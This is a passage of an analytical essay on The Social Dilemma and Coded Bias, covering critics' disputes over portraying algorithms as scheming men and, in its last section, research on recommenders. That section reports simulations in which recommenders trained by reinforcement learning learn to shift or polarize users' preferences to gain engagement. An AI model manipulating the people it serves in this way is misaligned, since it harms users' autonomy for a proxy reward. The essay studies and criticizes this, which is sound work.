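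Matching had a similar problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019. Truthout's *Facial Recognition Technology and AI Are Tainted With Racial Bias*, which doesn't name the study it cites, gives the famous figure that Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times as likely as white ones to be misidentified. That range applied to false matches between two photographs, and the difference varied widely between algorithms. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference when searching a large database.

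In Coded Bias, the campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that 98% of the matches from police cameras in London were wrong. That is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of passers-by the software misjudged. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera, one of them is on the watchlist, and the software wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will produce about 50 false alerts and at most one correct one, so at least 98% of its alerts will be wrong. If the false match rate were ten times as high for Black passers-by as for others, police would also wrongly stop ten times as large a share of them. In one scene, plainclothes officers search and fingerprint a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform before telling him he isn't the person they're looking for.

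### Institutions, and a voice that denies fault

*Coded Bias* usually connects such harms to an organization that chose to use the software. The London police parked a van with cameras on a public street. A Brooklyn landlord wanted facial recognition at the entrance to his tenants' building. Houston's school district judged its teachers with a partly secret formula, which rated Daniel Santos, twice Teacher of the Year, as a bad teacher. No single person need have intended the errors, but people signed contracts for the software and acted on its results. One interviewee says the question is "What will the powerful do to us with the AI?" rather than what AI will do on its own.

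Blaming institutions leads to more specific remedies than blaming technology in general. In *Coded Bias*, the Brooklyn tenants protest until the landlord withdraws his application, Houston's teachers sue, and three American cities ban some uses of facial recognition. Cathy O'Neil, who also appears in *The Social Dilemma*, wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to make companies prove an algorithm is fair and legal before they use it. In June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would withhold it from the police. Kantayya welcomed this in an interview with Per Morten Mjølkeråen (2020), *HotDocs Interview*, but said the decision should not be up to the companies.

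*Coded Bias* does contain a talking AI, though it has a smaller role than the three men Kartheiser plays in *The Social Dilemma*. It begins by greeting the world over moving sound waves. As San Jose Inside explains, this is a robotic voice reading tweets by Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Twitter users taught Tay to post racist abuse within hours of its release in 2016. TNW's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021) calls the voice Tay's own, but Tay wrote tweets and had no voice.

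Kantayya told Filmmaker Magazine that the narrator's words come from Tay's actual transcripts for about half the film, until Tay "dies" and a woman's voice that sounds a bit like Siri reads scripted lines. TNW reports that an actor performed them.

The scripted voice calls itself an invisible gatekeeper with many names. After the story of the Houston teachers, it admits that it sometimes misclassifies people and adds, "These mistakes are not my fault. I was optimized for efficiency." This is literally true, since a formula can't be at fault, but it also sounds like an official blaming a computer. Unlike Kartheiser's characters, who plot against Ben, this narrator plots against nobody and directs the viewer's attention to the people who optimized it.

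The device still has drawbacks. The same voice speaks for a chatbot, a teacher's score and a sentencing tool, although these work quite differently and only the chatbot learned from trolls. Kantayya modeled the narrator on HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but when she asked a group of high school students whether they had seen that film, none raised a hand. Without the reference, they could have missed the irony.

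*Coded Bias* blames an institution, but it too is inaccurate when it repeats the myth that every Chinese citizen has a social credit score. Kantayya described that sequence to Mjølkeråen as "sort of a Black Mirror episode inside of a documentary".

The film comes closest to discussing a recommender feed when it describes an experiment that Facebook ran on 61 million people during the 2010 US elections. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci explains that showing users which of their friends had voted sent about 300,000 more people to the polls. That is roughly one extra voter for every 200 users, achieved without using psychological profiles. She compares this with the 100,000 or so votes that decided the 2016 presidential election. The comparison works only if Facebook showed the message mainly to one side's supporters in the closest states, since a message to everyone would bring out voters for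 both candidates. She worries that Facebook could do this without anyone noticing, but she does not claim that it has.

### "No one bad guy"

In *The Social Dilemma*, Lynn Fox, who worked at Apple, Google and Twitter, says, "There's no one bad guy." Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive, believes nobody intended the consequences. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the film, Joe Toscano, who left Google over ethical concerns, says he doesn't think "these guys set out to be evil" and blames the business model. Tristan Harris thinks people are trapped by that model and by pressure from shareholders. The film's only visible villains, however, are the three algorithm characters played by Vincent Kartheiser, who face no such pressure and seem to enjoy their work.

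The interviews don't entirely agree about the designers' intentions. The film also includes Sean Parker's admission that he and other founders knowingly exploited human psychology. Seibert and Parker could both be right, because a designer can mean to make an app hard to put down without meaning to divide a country. But that excuses the designers only for the division, and several people are still to blame for making apps hard to put down, even if there is no *one* bad guy.

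The business model explains why the harm continues. Alex Roetter, Twitter's former senior vice president of engineering, says a company could shut down its service, but that would destroy perhaps $20 billion of shareholder value and get the company sued. Otherwise, he says, it has to increase revenue and usage every quarter, and change gets harder as it grows. This explains the harm better than the control room does, but it leaves out the original choice of business model.

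### The insiders and their critics

Elizabeth Pankova argued in The New Republic that The Social Dilemma spares the people who made those choices. She thought it a waste of money to hire an actor to play the algorithm when the film had real creators of algorithms on camera. In her view, the opening shots of them sipping coffee and fidgeting present powerful people as normal guys with nerves, and the talk of a big, bad "system" then relieves them of responsibility. She found no political message beyond "a nod at 'regulation'" and complained that the closing advice, such as turning off notifications, leaves viewers to solve the dilemma.

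Maria Farrell had described this kind of insider six months before the film reached Netflix. In *The Prodigal Tech Bro* (2020), she wrote about technology executives who suddenly find their former employers toxic and reinvent themselves as experts on taming them. She called them generally thoughtful and well-meaning, but asked why they received so much of the attention and money available to critics. Farrell's *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020) observes that the executives' version of the Bible story leaves out the part where the prodigal son hits rock bottom in a pigsty and comes home asking to be a servant. The essay also argues, in a passage Nicolas Hoizey (2020) quoted on his blog, that if people who share responsibility control the story, "we never get to the bottom of how and why we got here".

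Farrell writes only about men, but her criticism also applies to Kaiser's role in *The Great Hack*. Privacy International noted that the film doesn't mention that, only days before Kaiser went public, *The Guardian* had linked her to an alleged smear campaign in Nigeria. *Coded Bias* relies much less on repentant insiders. O'Neil describes leaving a hedge fund because she was part of the problem, but most of the experts are researchers and campaigners, and most are women. Kantayya told Mjølkeråen that her film reverses the gender ratio of most technology films. *The Social Dilemma* also interviews outside critics, including the scholar Shoshana Zuboff and the journalist Maria Ressa, but it gives Harris far more time than either.

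Raicu answered Pankova in October 2020. She thought it mattered that so many Silicon Valley insiders were calling for regulation, because the industry had long told a different story. She also pointed out that when US Senator Dan Sullivan asks Harris who is responsible, Harris says the platforms are. She read the tips over the credits as self-defense for people waiting, or pushing, for regulators to act.

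The transcript of The Social Dilemma supports Pankova on regulation. Toscano proposes taxing companies on the data they hold, and Sandy Parakilas, formerly of Facebook, points to the lack of privacy law. Zuboff, whom Pankova doesn't mention, goes well beyond a nod to regulation. She wants to outlaw markets in predictions of human behavior, as countries outlaw the sale of organs.

Raicu's answer that "the platforms" are responsible is weaker on the insiders, because it identifies companies but no decisions, and the film's interviewees included people who had made some. Tim Kendall recalls that Facebook hired him to work out how it would make money, and that he was "clearly one of the people" pointing toward advertising, which he thought the most elegant model. The other interviewees blame this business model for almost everything, but the film moves on without anyone asking him what the alternatives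 were.

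## The dispute over the three men, 2020 to 2021

The argument began shortly before the Netflix release and ran into early 2021. Pankova complained in The New Republic that the men in the control room draw blame away from the people who built the real software. Many other critics complained that the men give viewers a false idea of how that software works. The filmmakers explained their reasons in several interviews, but the earliest, at Sundance, came before most of the objections, so their replies don't always address the criticism directly.

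### Harm without ill intent

Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics Program at Santa Clara University, called the three men perhaps the most egregious of the filmmakers' choices. Her argument goes roughly like this:

The film's experts explain that algorithms can have terrible results even when no one intends harm, and that algorithms make choices very differently from people.

Premise 2: The control room shows three men who discuss how to manipulate a boy and then do it.

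Conclusion: The control room contradicts the experts and undermines what they are trying to teach.

Vickie Curtis, one of the film's writers, agrees with the first premise. She told Connecticut College that no person makes these decisions and that the people running the company don't know what the algorithm is deciding or why. It spreads outrage because outrage holds attention, she said, "not because it wants anything bad for humans". On this view, the men represent a nonhuman process, and the viewer should ignore whatever is human about them. But the scenes don't indicate what to ignore, and audiences normally judge someone's intentions by the things an actor adds to a part, such as a face, a tone of voice and a laugh.

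A better reply is that the experts are less consistent than Raicu suggests. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, Tristan Harris says of YouTube's flat-earth recommendations that it's not as if anybody wants this to happen. Earlier, however, he contrasts social media with a tool that waits patiently for someone to pick it up, saying that social media "wants things from you" and has its own goals and its own means of pursuing them. Bailey Richardson, an early Instagram employee, says the algorithm has a mind of its own, by which she means that the machine keeps changing after a person has built it. The director, Jeff Orlowski, used similar language in Science & Film's *Unwitting Victims*, his Sundance interview, saying that these tools have "their own intentions and their own goals".

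The control room scenes therefore contradict some of the interviews and illustrate others, so it is unfair to blame the acted scenes alone. That hardly excuses the film, because a viewer who ignored the actors, as Raicu recommends, would still hear in the interviews that the software wants something.

Raicu also noticed that the technologists keep admitting to being addicted themselves. When an interviewer says he feels like a lab rat, Sandy Parakilas answers that everyone is one. The three men are not addicted, which is correct as a portrayal of software, because a formula can't be. But the men also do the work of designers and executives, and their scenes leave out something the film's interviews convey well, which is that the people who operate the system can also be its users. Tim Kendall, by then president of Pinterest, describes standing in his pantry at home, typing emails or looking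 at Pinterest, while his two young children needed his attention.

### The cabal question

In October 2020 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz put a related objection to Harris in an interview, *‘Social Dilemma’ Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*. He began by citing two other journalists. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* could see how a believer in QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret elite, might swap it for a theory about a cabal in California. Casey Newton of *Platformer* thought the film's "cartoon super villain view" mirrored right-wing conspiracy theories.

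Harris said that this misrepresented the film. He said it claims that the platforms have become a "digital Frankenstein" that nobody understands, not that ten insiders are scheming for profit. Kantrowitz replied that viewers still see three men working out how to manipulate somebody.

Harris then defended the characters as "really not far from the truth". He said Facebook did have a growth team, which built a feature called People You May Know. An early Facebook insider had told him that users who added friends unprompted ended up with about 150 on average. That wasn't enough for the company, so it built software to suggest the friends who would get a person to use the site most. He described the way Twitter suggests accounts to follow in the same terms.

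When Kantrowitz asked again whether it was a disconnect to deny a cabal and then show three men, Harris conceded that this was "a fair critique", but pointed out that he was a subject of the film, not its director. As he understood the script, the men were meant to be amoral algorithms, each maximizing its own goal. He said he might have missed a little moustache-twirling in the performance, if there was any.

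His example of the growth team partly supports the film, because it shows that companies do pursue the goals that the three men are named after. But it also counts against the film, because it shows that a group of people planned together how to make others use a website more. They weren't a cabal, because their work was an ordinary job and they needn't have wished anyone harm. Harris and Kantrowitz argued as if the only choices were a secret conspiracy and a system that nobody controls, but a department with a target is neither.

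At least one reviewer thought the film was about powerful individuals. Reason (2020), a libertarian magazine, called it paranoid and said it treats nearly everyone as a helpless puppet of Mark Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Neither man is in the control room. The reviewer was describing the whole film, so his impression may not come from the acted scenes, but it conflicts with Harris's view that the film has no puppet masters.

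Zachary Loeb had the opposite worry, that no real person would be held responsible. In *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, a long review for the journal *boundary 2*, he describes the men as scheming and notes that the interviewees take credit for inventing things in one scene and say in the next that nobody is really to blame for them. The two complaints are compatible, because a film can persuade its audience that somebody is in control without showing who it is.

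### Silly scenes and an invisible subject

Most reviewers who disliked the control room found it badly done or unnecessary. Kennedy (2020) made this case most carefully in *Put down that phone, urges doc in ‘The Social Dilemma’*, a review for the Associated Press. He wrote that the film's own experts establish that the algorithm has no agency beyond its program, and asked, "Why humanize code?" He particularly disliked its portrayal as a sleazy middle-aged man. Swinburne University's *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media* (2020) called the metaphor a little creepy in its implications. The Seven Days reviewer thought the film was better when it stayed with its supposedly boring experts.

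Others enjoyed it. Splice Today's *App Trap* panned the family scenes but called Kartheiser perfect casting, since shady manipulation is common to the 1960s advertising world of *Mad Men* and the algorithms of 2020. Adi Robertson wrote in her *Verge* review, *Telling people to delete Facebook won't fix the internet*, that watching the smirking men ruin a boy's life might be the most fun anyone will have learning about push notifications.

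Orlowski answered the charge that the scenes were unnecessary by arguing that their subject is invisible. He told Science & Film that one of his main questions was how to help the public think about what happens on the other side of the screen. He had faced the same difficulty in *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*, his films about melting glaciers and dying reefs. His interviewer called the three men really effective and described second-guessing phone habits since seeing the film the day before, although this had caused more discomfort than change.

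The comparison with the earlier films is limited because a camera cannot record a ranking formula at work. A glacier retreats too slowly for anyone to watch, but a camera left in front of it for months will record the retreat, and the audience can see the actual ice. Orlowski had to invent a picture of an algorithm, and the audience had no way to check it.

Curtis's reason had more to do with the audience than the software. She told Connecticut College that the team had struggled for a long time to make the film more cinematic, because talking heads are hard to sit and watch, however compelling, and "that's not what cinema is for". Images or characters, she said, are supposed to draw people in. Orlowski told Moveable Fest that after years of filming in beautiful, remote places, he missed nature during all the sit-down interviews in the Bay Area. These are honest reasons for adding drama,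 but they would apply equally to any documentary built on interviews.

The strongest support for the control room comes from AI and Faith's *A Screenwriter and a Computer Scientist Critique The Social Dilemma*. Craig Detweiler, the screenwriter, said that giving AI a face, hands and a body "delivered the chills" the filmmakers were looking for. Gilad Berenstein, a start-up founder described in the title as a computer scientist, already knew how such algorithms worked, but the portrayal still disturbed him because it put a "sinister and deliberative face on this whole opaque operation".

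Berenstein meant this as praise, but it is almost exactly Raicu's objection. The software is opaque, but it isn't sinister and it doesn't deliberate. If he was frightened because the scenes show it as sinister and deliberating, they worked because of the part that critics call false. Being frightened is also different from understanding, and Berenstein credited the interviewees' explanations of A/B testing, rather than these scenes, with what viewers would learn.

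### Facebook's reply

Facebook published a response, *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong*, in 2020. In seven points, the company accused the film of burying the substance in sensationalism and disputed its claims. On algorithms, the subject of the control room scenes, Facebook said that portraying them as "mad" may be good fodder for conspiracy documentaries, but the reality is a lot less entertaining. It said its algorithms keep the platform relevant and useful. It also complained that the filmmakers had left out the companies' current employees.

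Facebook had an obvious interest in saying that algorithms merely improve people's experience, since the film attacks the company's main source of income. A filmmaker likewise has an interest in portraying them as villains. The word "mad" is also inaccurate. Kartheiser's characters are methodical for most of the film, and critics complain that they are too rational and too well informed.

In its rebuttal, Facebook said that its News Feed teams are "not incentivized" to build features that increase the time people spend, and that a 2018 ranking change had cut use by 50 million hours a day. Even if accurate, these claims cover only the staff's incentives and one measure of engagement. A feed can rank posts by how many comments they are likely to get even if its team has no target for viewing time. The rebuttal therefore gives a reason to doubt that anyone at Facebook behaved like the three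 men, but it doesn't show that the formula worked differently from the one they represent.

Its point that Netflix also uses an algorithm to decide who might want to watch *The Social Dilemma* is hard to dismiss. Pixel Envy's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Dilemma* quotes the blogger Mike Masnick, who makes the same point and notes that Netflix once offered $1 million for a better recommendation algorithm. This doesn't make the film's claims about Facebook false, but viewers would have found it harder to treat the control room as somebody else's problem if it had also recommended documentaries.

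### Intention, unity and attention

Critics often ran together three different complaints about the control room, and the replies to them are not equally good.

Raicu and Kantrowitz object mainly to false intention, meaning that the film shows the men deliberately doing what they do to Ben and knowing that it may hurt him. Curtis and Harris reply that the algorithm is indifferent or amoral. This corrects the film more than it defends it, because it tells readers of the interviews what the scenes were supposed to convey.

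A review by the neurologist Steven Novella suggests that some viewers needed the correction. In his *Review of The Social Dilemma* (2020), Novella calls the acted scenes forced and cheesy and says they added nothing to his understanding, but he also says the film changed his mind. He had thought that algorithms gave users what they wanted in order to keep them. He now believed that the manipulation was much more conscious and that rabbit holes of conspiracy theories were "a deliberate feature". The interviewees don't go that far. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, says in the film that polarization is extremely efficient at keeping people watching, which explains why an algorithm would arrive at it without anyone asking for it. Novella may have got his idea from the interviews, including Sean Parker's confession, so his review doesn't prove that the control room scenes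 mislead people. But although he is a professional skeptic and disliked the acted scenes, he came away with roughly the belief that Raicu feared they would encourage.

The complaint of false unity is that the men turn many separate things into one. Justin Rosenstein's remark in the film that "an AI" is just a metaphor for many programs partly answers this, and giving the three characters different goals also helps a little. The remark doesn't address intention, since a thousand programs could in principle serve a single schemer.

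Robertson's version of the complaint is broader, and Rosenstein's remark doesn't answer it. She wrote that neat unified theories, including the "tiny evil server men", mix up the problems of particular platforms with those of mass communication online and of bad actors outside the technology industry. Her best example is WhatsApp, a private messaging service that doesn't rank what people see, where false rumors still led to lynchings in India. Several far-right killers apparently were radicalized on small forums not driven mainly by algorithms or profit. She accepted that big platforms matter, since QAnon started on the message boards 4chan and 8chan but spread through Facebook's group recommendations. The three men could explain that spread, but not where QAnon came from.

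Kantrowitz also raised WhatsApp with Harris. Harris answered that its owner's advertising business pays for it and that it brings people back in similar ways, such as read receipts that make them feel guilty for not replying. That explains why people keep checking their messages, but not why they forward false ones. Kantrowitz suspected that the share and retweet buttons did more damage than ranking. Harris said he thought of the film as including the buttons, because the algorithms wouldn't work if people didn't press them. By then "the algorithm" covered the ranking software, the buttons and the people pressing them, and Robertson objects to this kind of merging.

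False attention is the complaint that the men study one particular boy. Critics raised it less often, but this attention may be the most misleading feature of the scenes, and none of the filmmakers' replies defends it. Curtis concedes the point when she says that the algorithm doesn't know it is interacting with people. Harris comes closest to a defense when he mentions suggested friends, which do differ from one user to the next. But a personal result doesn't require personal attention, since the software runs the same calculations for everyone.

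The difference matters for how people protect themselves. Someone who imagines three men watching him may feel safe because he thinks he is too dull for anyone to bother manipulating, but a formula applies to dull people too.

### Whether the film needed characters

The case for the control room as a necessity, put together from Orlowski's and Curtis's interviews, has three premises:

Premise 1: The public cannot see what ranking software does.

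Premise 2: People need some picture of it before they can understand the harm.

Premise 3: Interviews alone will not hold a large audience for an hour and a half.

Conclusion: The film had to turn the algorithms into characters.

Raicu supports the first two premises by pointing out that many keen users don't realize an algorithm selects the posts in their feeds. She rejects the third and thinks the interviews alone would have helped many non-experts, though nobody can say how many people would have watched an interviews-only version. But even if all three premises are true, they show only that the film needed a picture and some drama, not that the picture had to be a person.

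The interviewees themselves offer plenty of other pictures, which Scraps from the Loft's transcript preserves:

| Image, and who uses it | What it explains | What it would lose in place of the three men |
|---|---|---|
| A voodoo doll (Harris) | A company builds a model of each user from past clicks and predicts the next one | The conflict between goals; it also implies someone holding the pins |
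| A tilted floor (Aza Raskin) | A slight push changes what billions of people do | The differences between one person's feed and another's |
| A Wikipedia with a different entry for each reader (Jaron Lanier) | Someone else pays to change what each person sees | The user's part in training the system |
| 2.7 billion *Truman Shows* (Roger McNamee) | Each user lives in a separate reality | The reason a company would want this |
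| A slot machine (Harris) | Unpredictable rewards make people check again | Any sense that the machine learns about the player |
| Dials (Kendall) | Executives decide how much growth or advertising they want | How the software finds posts that deliver it |

Not all of these are improvements. In *The Truman Show*, a producer and his crew watch one man around the clock and deliberately deceive him, so McNamee's image wrongly implies the same intent and attention as the control room. A voodoo doll suggests that whoever holds the model controls the person, but a real model only predicts, often badly. *The Social Dilemma* also already had something close to the doll in its glowing figure of Ben.

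Raskin's tilted floor is the most accurate image because it shows harm spread across many people, with no one scheming against them or watching them. He says that people remain free to walk uphill but fewer of them do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users would watch a certain conspiracy video anyway, and that a small change in ranking raises this to 3%. Among 2.7 billion users, that is 27 million extra viewers out of 81 million. No one could tell which third of the viewers watched because of the change, and no one would have had to think about any of them.

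But the tilted floor would be difficult to build a story on. To explain the tilt, the film would also have to show who tilted the floor, and Ben would be one figure among billions, sliding a few inches. The three men can react when he puts his phone down, try one thing after another and disagree about which goal comes first. None of the interviewees' images can show a series of decisions like that, and most last only a few sentences.

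Some critics suggested doing without any such device. Christian Sauvé, reviewing the film on his website, thought *You're Soaking in It*, a little-known Canadian documentary from 2017, explained advertising algorithms far better by sticking to facts. The documentary's obscurity weakens that argument, since Orlowski was trying to reach the public, though the two films differed in much more than their use of actors. Kennedy wanted interviews with real teenagers, and Orlowski told Moveable Fest that he wished he had talked to more of them.

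The film has one good scene of this kind. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke's 15-year-old son guesses that he uses his phone for an hour or an hour and a half a day. They check, and it is two hours and 50 minutes. The scene needs no actors and is more convincing than anything that happens to Ben, but it shows only that the boy misjudged his own habits, not how the software encouraged them.

Detweiler thought the film reached people in a way that earlier warnings, including his own 2013 book *iGods*, had not. Besides the characters, he credited the insiders' confessions, which affect an audience more than an outsider's criticism does, and the film's release in an election year, after Congress had questioned the companies. Many people contacted him afterwards to say "See? I knew it". The film seems to have confirmed what they already suspected.

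Orlowski could also have kept the men and made them less misleading. He could have used Kendall's dials to introduce an executive who sets the men's targets, which would have answered some of the complaints about blame. A single wide shot of the control room, with the three men handling millions of glowing figures at once and unable to tell Ben from the others, would have corrected the impression that they were watching him in particular. The film could have kept its best jokes with either change, though it would probably have been less frightening.

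## Whether a recommender behaves like an agent: theory and simulation since 2019

Since 2019, some computer scientists have argued that certain recommenders can learn to change their users' tastes because the change brings more engagement later. In *The Social Dilemma*, the three men played by Vincent Kartheiser do roughly this to Ben, a boy they are trying to keep on his phone. Several critics of the film assumed that ranking software has nothing in common with these men. If the computer scientists are right, the men's control room is a crude but useful model of such recommenders. It is a worse model of software that only predicts the next response, because the three men plan ahead.

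### When it helps to treat software as if it had a goal

In books such as *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance works from its purpose, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes it has goals and asks what would serve them. One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could work out its next move from its circuits, but a good player can often guess it by assuming that the computer wants to win.

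The intentional stance is useful when it predicts something a simpler description would miss. Dennett pointed out that we could describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but this predicts nothing we didn't already expect. Describing a chess computer as wanting to win does help, because it predicts that the computer will look for a new route to the win when its opponent does something unexpected.

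A recommender is more like the chess computer. Someone who assumes that Ben's feed "wants" him to keep watching can predict, without knowing any of its weights, that it will drop soccer when he loses interest and try other topics until something holds his attention. But the prediction is only as good as the goal that the person attributes to the feed. If the software scores only Ben's next response, someone who thinks it wants him to become an extremist will wrongly expect it to keep pushing politics after he gets bored, and someone who thinks it cares whether he still uses the app next year will wrongly expect it to hold back when he has had enough for one night.

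### The next click and the one after it

Engineers call a recommender myopic if it is designed around only the user's next response. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that produces the highest total reward. A discount factor sets how much later rewards count. If it is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if it is 1, a click next month counts as much as a click now.

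In an example with invented numbers, a recommender shows a woman one video today and one tomorrow. Today she would click on a cooking video with probability 0.30 and on an angry political video with probability 0.20. The cooking video doesn't change her tastes, but the political video gets her interested in the argument, so that tomorrow she would click on another angry political video with probability 0.60.

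Cooking on both days: 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 expected clicks

Politics on both days: 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 expected clicks

The myopic recommender shows cooking on both days. A recommender trained on the two-day total learns to show politics, giving up 0.10 clicks today to gain 0.30 tomorrow. It would do the same with any discount factor above one third. Her tastes aren't part of its reward, and nobody instructed it to change them.

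A myopic system can also change people, but only as a side effect. If the political video's chance of being clicked today were 0.31, the myopic recommender would show it too, and the woman would end up just as angry. The two systems choose differently only when changing her means getting fewer clicks now.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reproduced in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that platforms typically design these algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. The way to do this, he says, is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people what they like. He argues that people with extreme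 political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm makes users more extreme. He compares the algorithm to "any rational entity" and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. According to Computing's *Social media*, he repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures and said that these algorithms were already better than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

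Russell's conclusion doesn't follow from his description of the software. He describes a system that maximizes only the probability of the next click. This is the myopic system in the example, which never gives up a click to gain more later. His argument works for systems that also optimize for later clicks.

The forum post also raises a practical doubt. It accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but expresses surprise at the claim that this is already happening. Making people more predictable is hard, so the benefit could easily be too small to distinguish from noise, and showing people what they already like would probably gain more. The post also distinguishes changing what someone wants from introducing them to a channel they hadn't heard of. One reply pointed to a paper in which Facebook described using reinforcement learning to adjust its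 notifications. This would give the software at least a theoretical incentive to change users, although the person replying couldn't tell whether the task required planning ahead.

### What happened in the simulations

A company may unintentionally build a far-sighted system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they will later receive, such as the mix of people who visit a news site. A recommender can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them easier to predict. Myopic training, which rewards only immediate results, usually keeps the software from learning the second method because the benefit comes later.

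To find out when the hidden incentive affects behavior, the team had a program play a repeated game against its own past self. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its present score should never cooperate, and ordinary training almost always produced that behavior. The researchers then kept the same reward but trained many copies at once, regularly replacing the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that had cooperated earlier were now receiving the extra points, so they tended to survive, and in large populations cooperation often became the dominant behavior.

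The researchers also built a simple simulation of a news site, where showing an article increases interest in its topic and users return more often if they like the top story. With the same selection procedure, recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. To remove the incentive, the researchers tried moving programs between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, which worked in the game but not on the news site.

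Companies do something similar when they run A/B tests and keep the winners. Carvalho's *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) describes thousands of engineers selecting recommenders that improve some metric. Each version may optimize only for the next response, but if one makes people a little more compulsive within a two-week test, it is more likely to win. The analogy is loose, because engineers can reject a winner they dislike, but it suggests that some of the foresight in the control room could belong to the testing process, even if the ranking program has none.

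In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) defined the version of this behavior that looks deliberate. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it has learned to make a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. The definition relies on a comparison with a world in which influence is impossible, so it requires no evidence about what the software "intends".

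In one simulation, a program makes 30 consecutive recommendations to a single user, each a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article. Partisan users become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the other, an effect loosely based on research into real social media users. The program learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing what the user liked and the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, which made the user more left-wing. It then showed left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users who were not in its training. It could not polarize centrists and simply showed them what they liked.

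The strategy loses clicks at first. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so each right-wing article loses about 0.3 clicks, or 2.4 over eight articles. The program makes up for this over the last 15 recommendations if it has raised the user's chance of clicking to 56%, and the simulation allowed that chance to rise as high as 75%.

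This strategy closely resembles a villain's plan, but the program has no model of a person. Its only input is six numbers: how many articles it has shown from each source, and how many of each the user has clicked on. The strategy also gained little, since a simpler one that recommended at random for ten turns and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. But repeated training kept producing the polarizing strategy, so a company can't assume that its software won't manipulate users just because doing so gains little.

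In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning. They measured engagement by how well the items chosen by simulated users matched the users' tastes at the time. They also scored those items against the users' initial tastes and against the tastes the users would have developed from seeing random recommendations. They rewarded a third recommender for doing well on all three measures.

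| Measure | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Match with starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Match with tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31%, but the items it recommended were worthless by the users' original standards. It had pushed most users toward the same tastes. The myopic system pushed them in the same direction, though less strongly. The third recommender largely avoided the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe its loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

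The researchers simulated all of these users and gave them tastes that recommendations could change. Carroll's team deliberately made users with certain tastes more predictable, and says that not every real setting will reward manipulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified. The experiments show that some training methods will produce recommenders that exploit a weakness in people if it exists, but not how large the weakness is in real people or that any platform has exploited it.

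### Real feeds and more realistic models

Reinforcement learning is also used outside simulations. Carroll's team cites work by YouTube, Meta and others in which it significantly improved the performance of real recommenders. But the scoring formula in the X code that Bekavac and Mayer audited has no term for how a post will change the user.

A feed can serve people badly without such a term. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (August 2026) reported on a Stanford-led study of X's "For You" feed, which found that the algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest and fills the feed accordingly. Software could make this mistake about what people want now without planning ahead or changing anybody, so the finding does not test Russell's claim, even though it concerns a real platform.

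Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society*, came to a similar conclusion using a model they fitted to French political activity on Twitter. Their simulated recommender ranks messages by the probability that a user will share them and does no long-run planning. Like the real users, the simulated ones are somewhat more likely to stop and read negative messages. The recommender learned this small bias and repeatedly acted on it, overexposing users to negative content by up to 300% in some cases. Toxic users were more than twice as common among the most influential 1% as in the whole population.

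Carvalho's toy society shows another way a recommender can gain from making things worse. Its members either cooperate with their neighbors or cheat them, and look for a new contact only when a neighbor cheats. If engagement is measured by the number of new contacts people seek, a recommender can increase it by introducing them to more cheats. Recommenders that maximized engagement usually, but not always, left this society worse off than those that maximized cooperation.

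The strongest case against seeing a recommender as an agent comes from Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He writes that even "the recommendation algorithm" on a large platform is a suite of algorithms. Other programs analyze posts, target advertisements or suggest friends. A company may care about revenue and about users coming back, but these goals are little use to software choosing a post for one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to measure the long-term effect of that choice.

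When platforms do consider longer-term effects, it is often because people choose to. Narayanan mentions a Facebook test in which extra notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year, and someone had to decide to keep that test running. Narayanan also compares platforms to road traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down even though no driver wants that.

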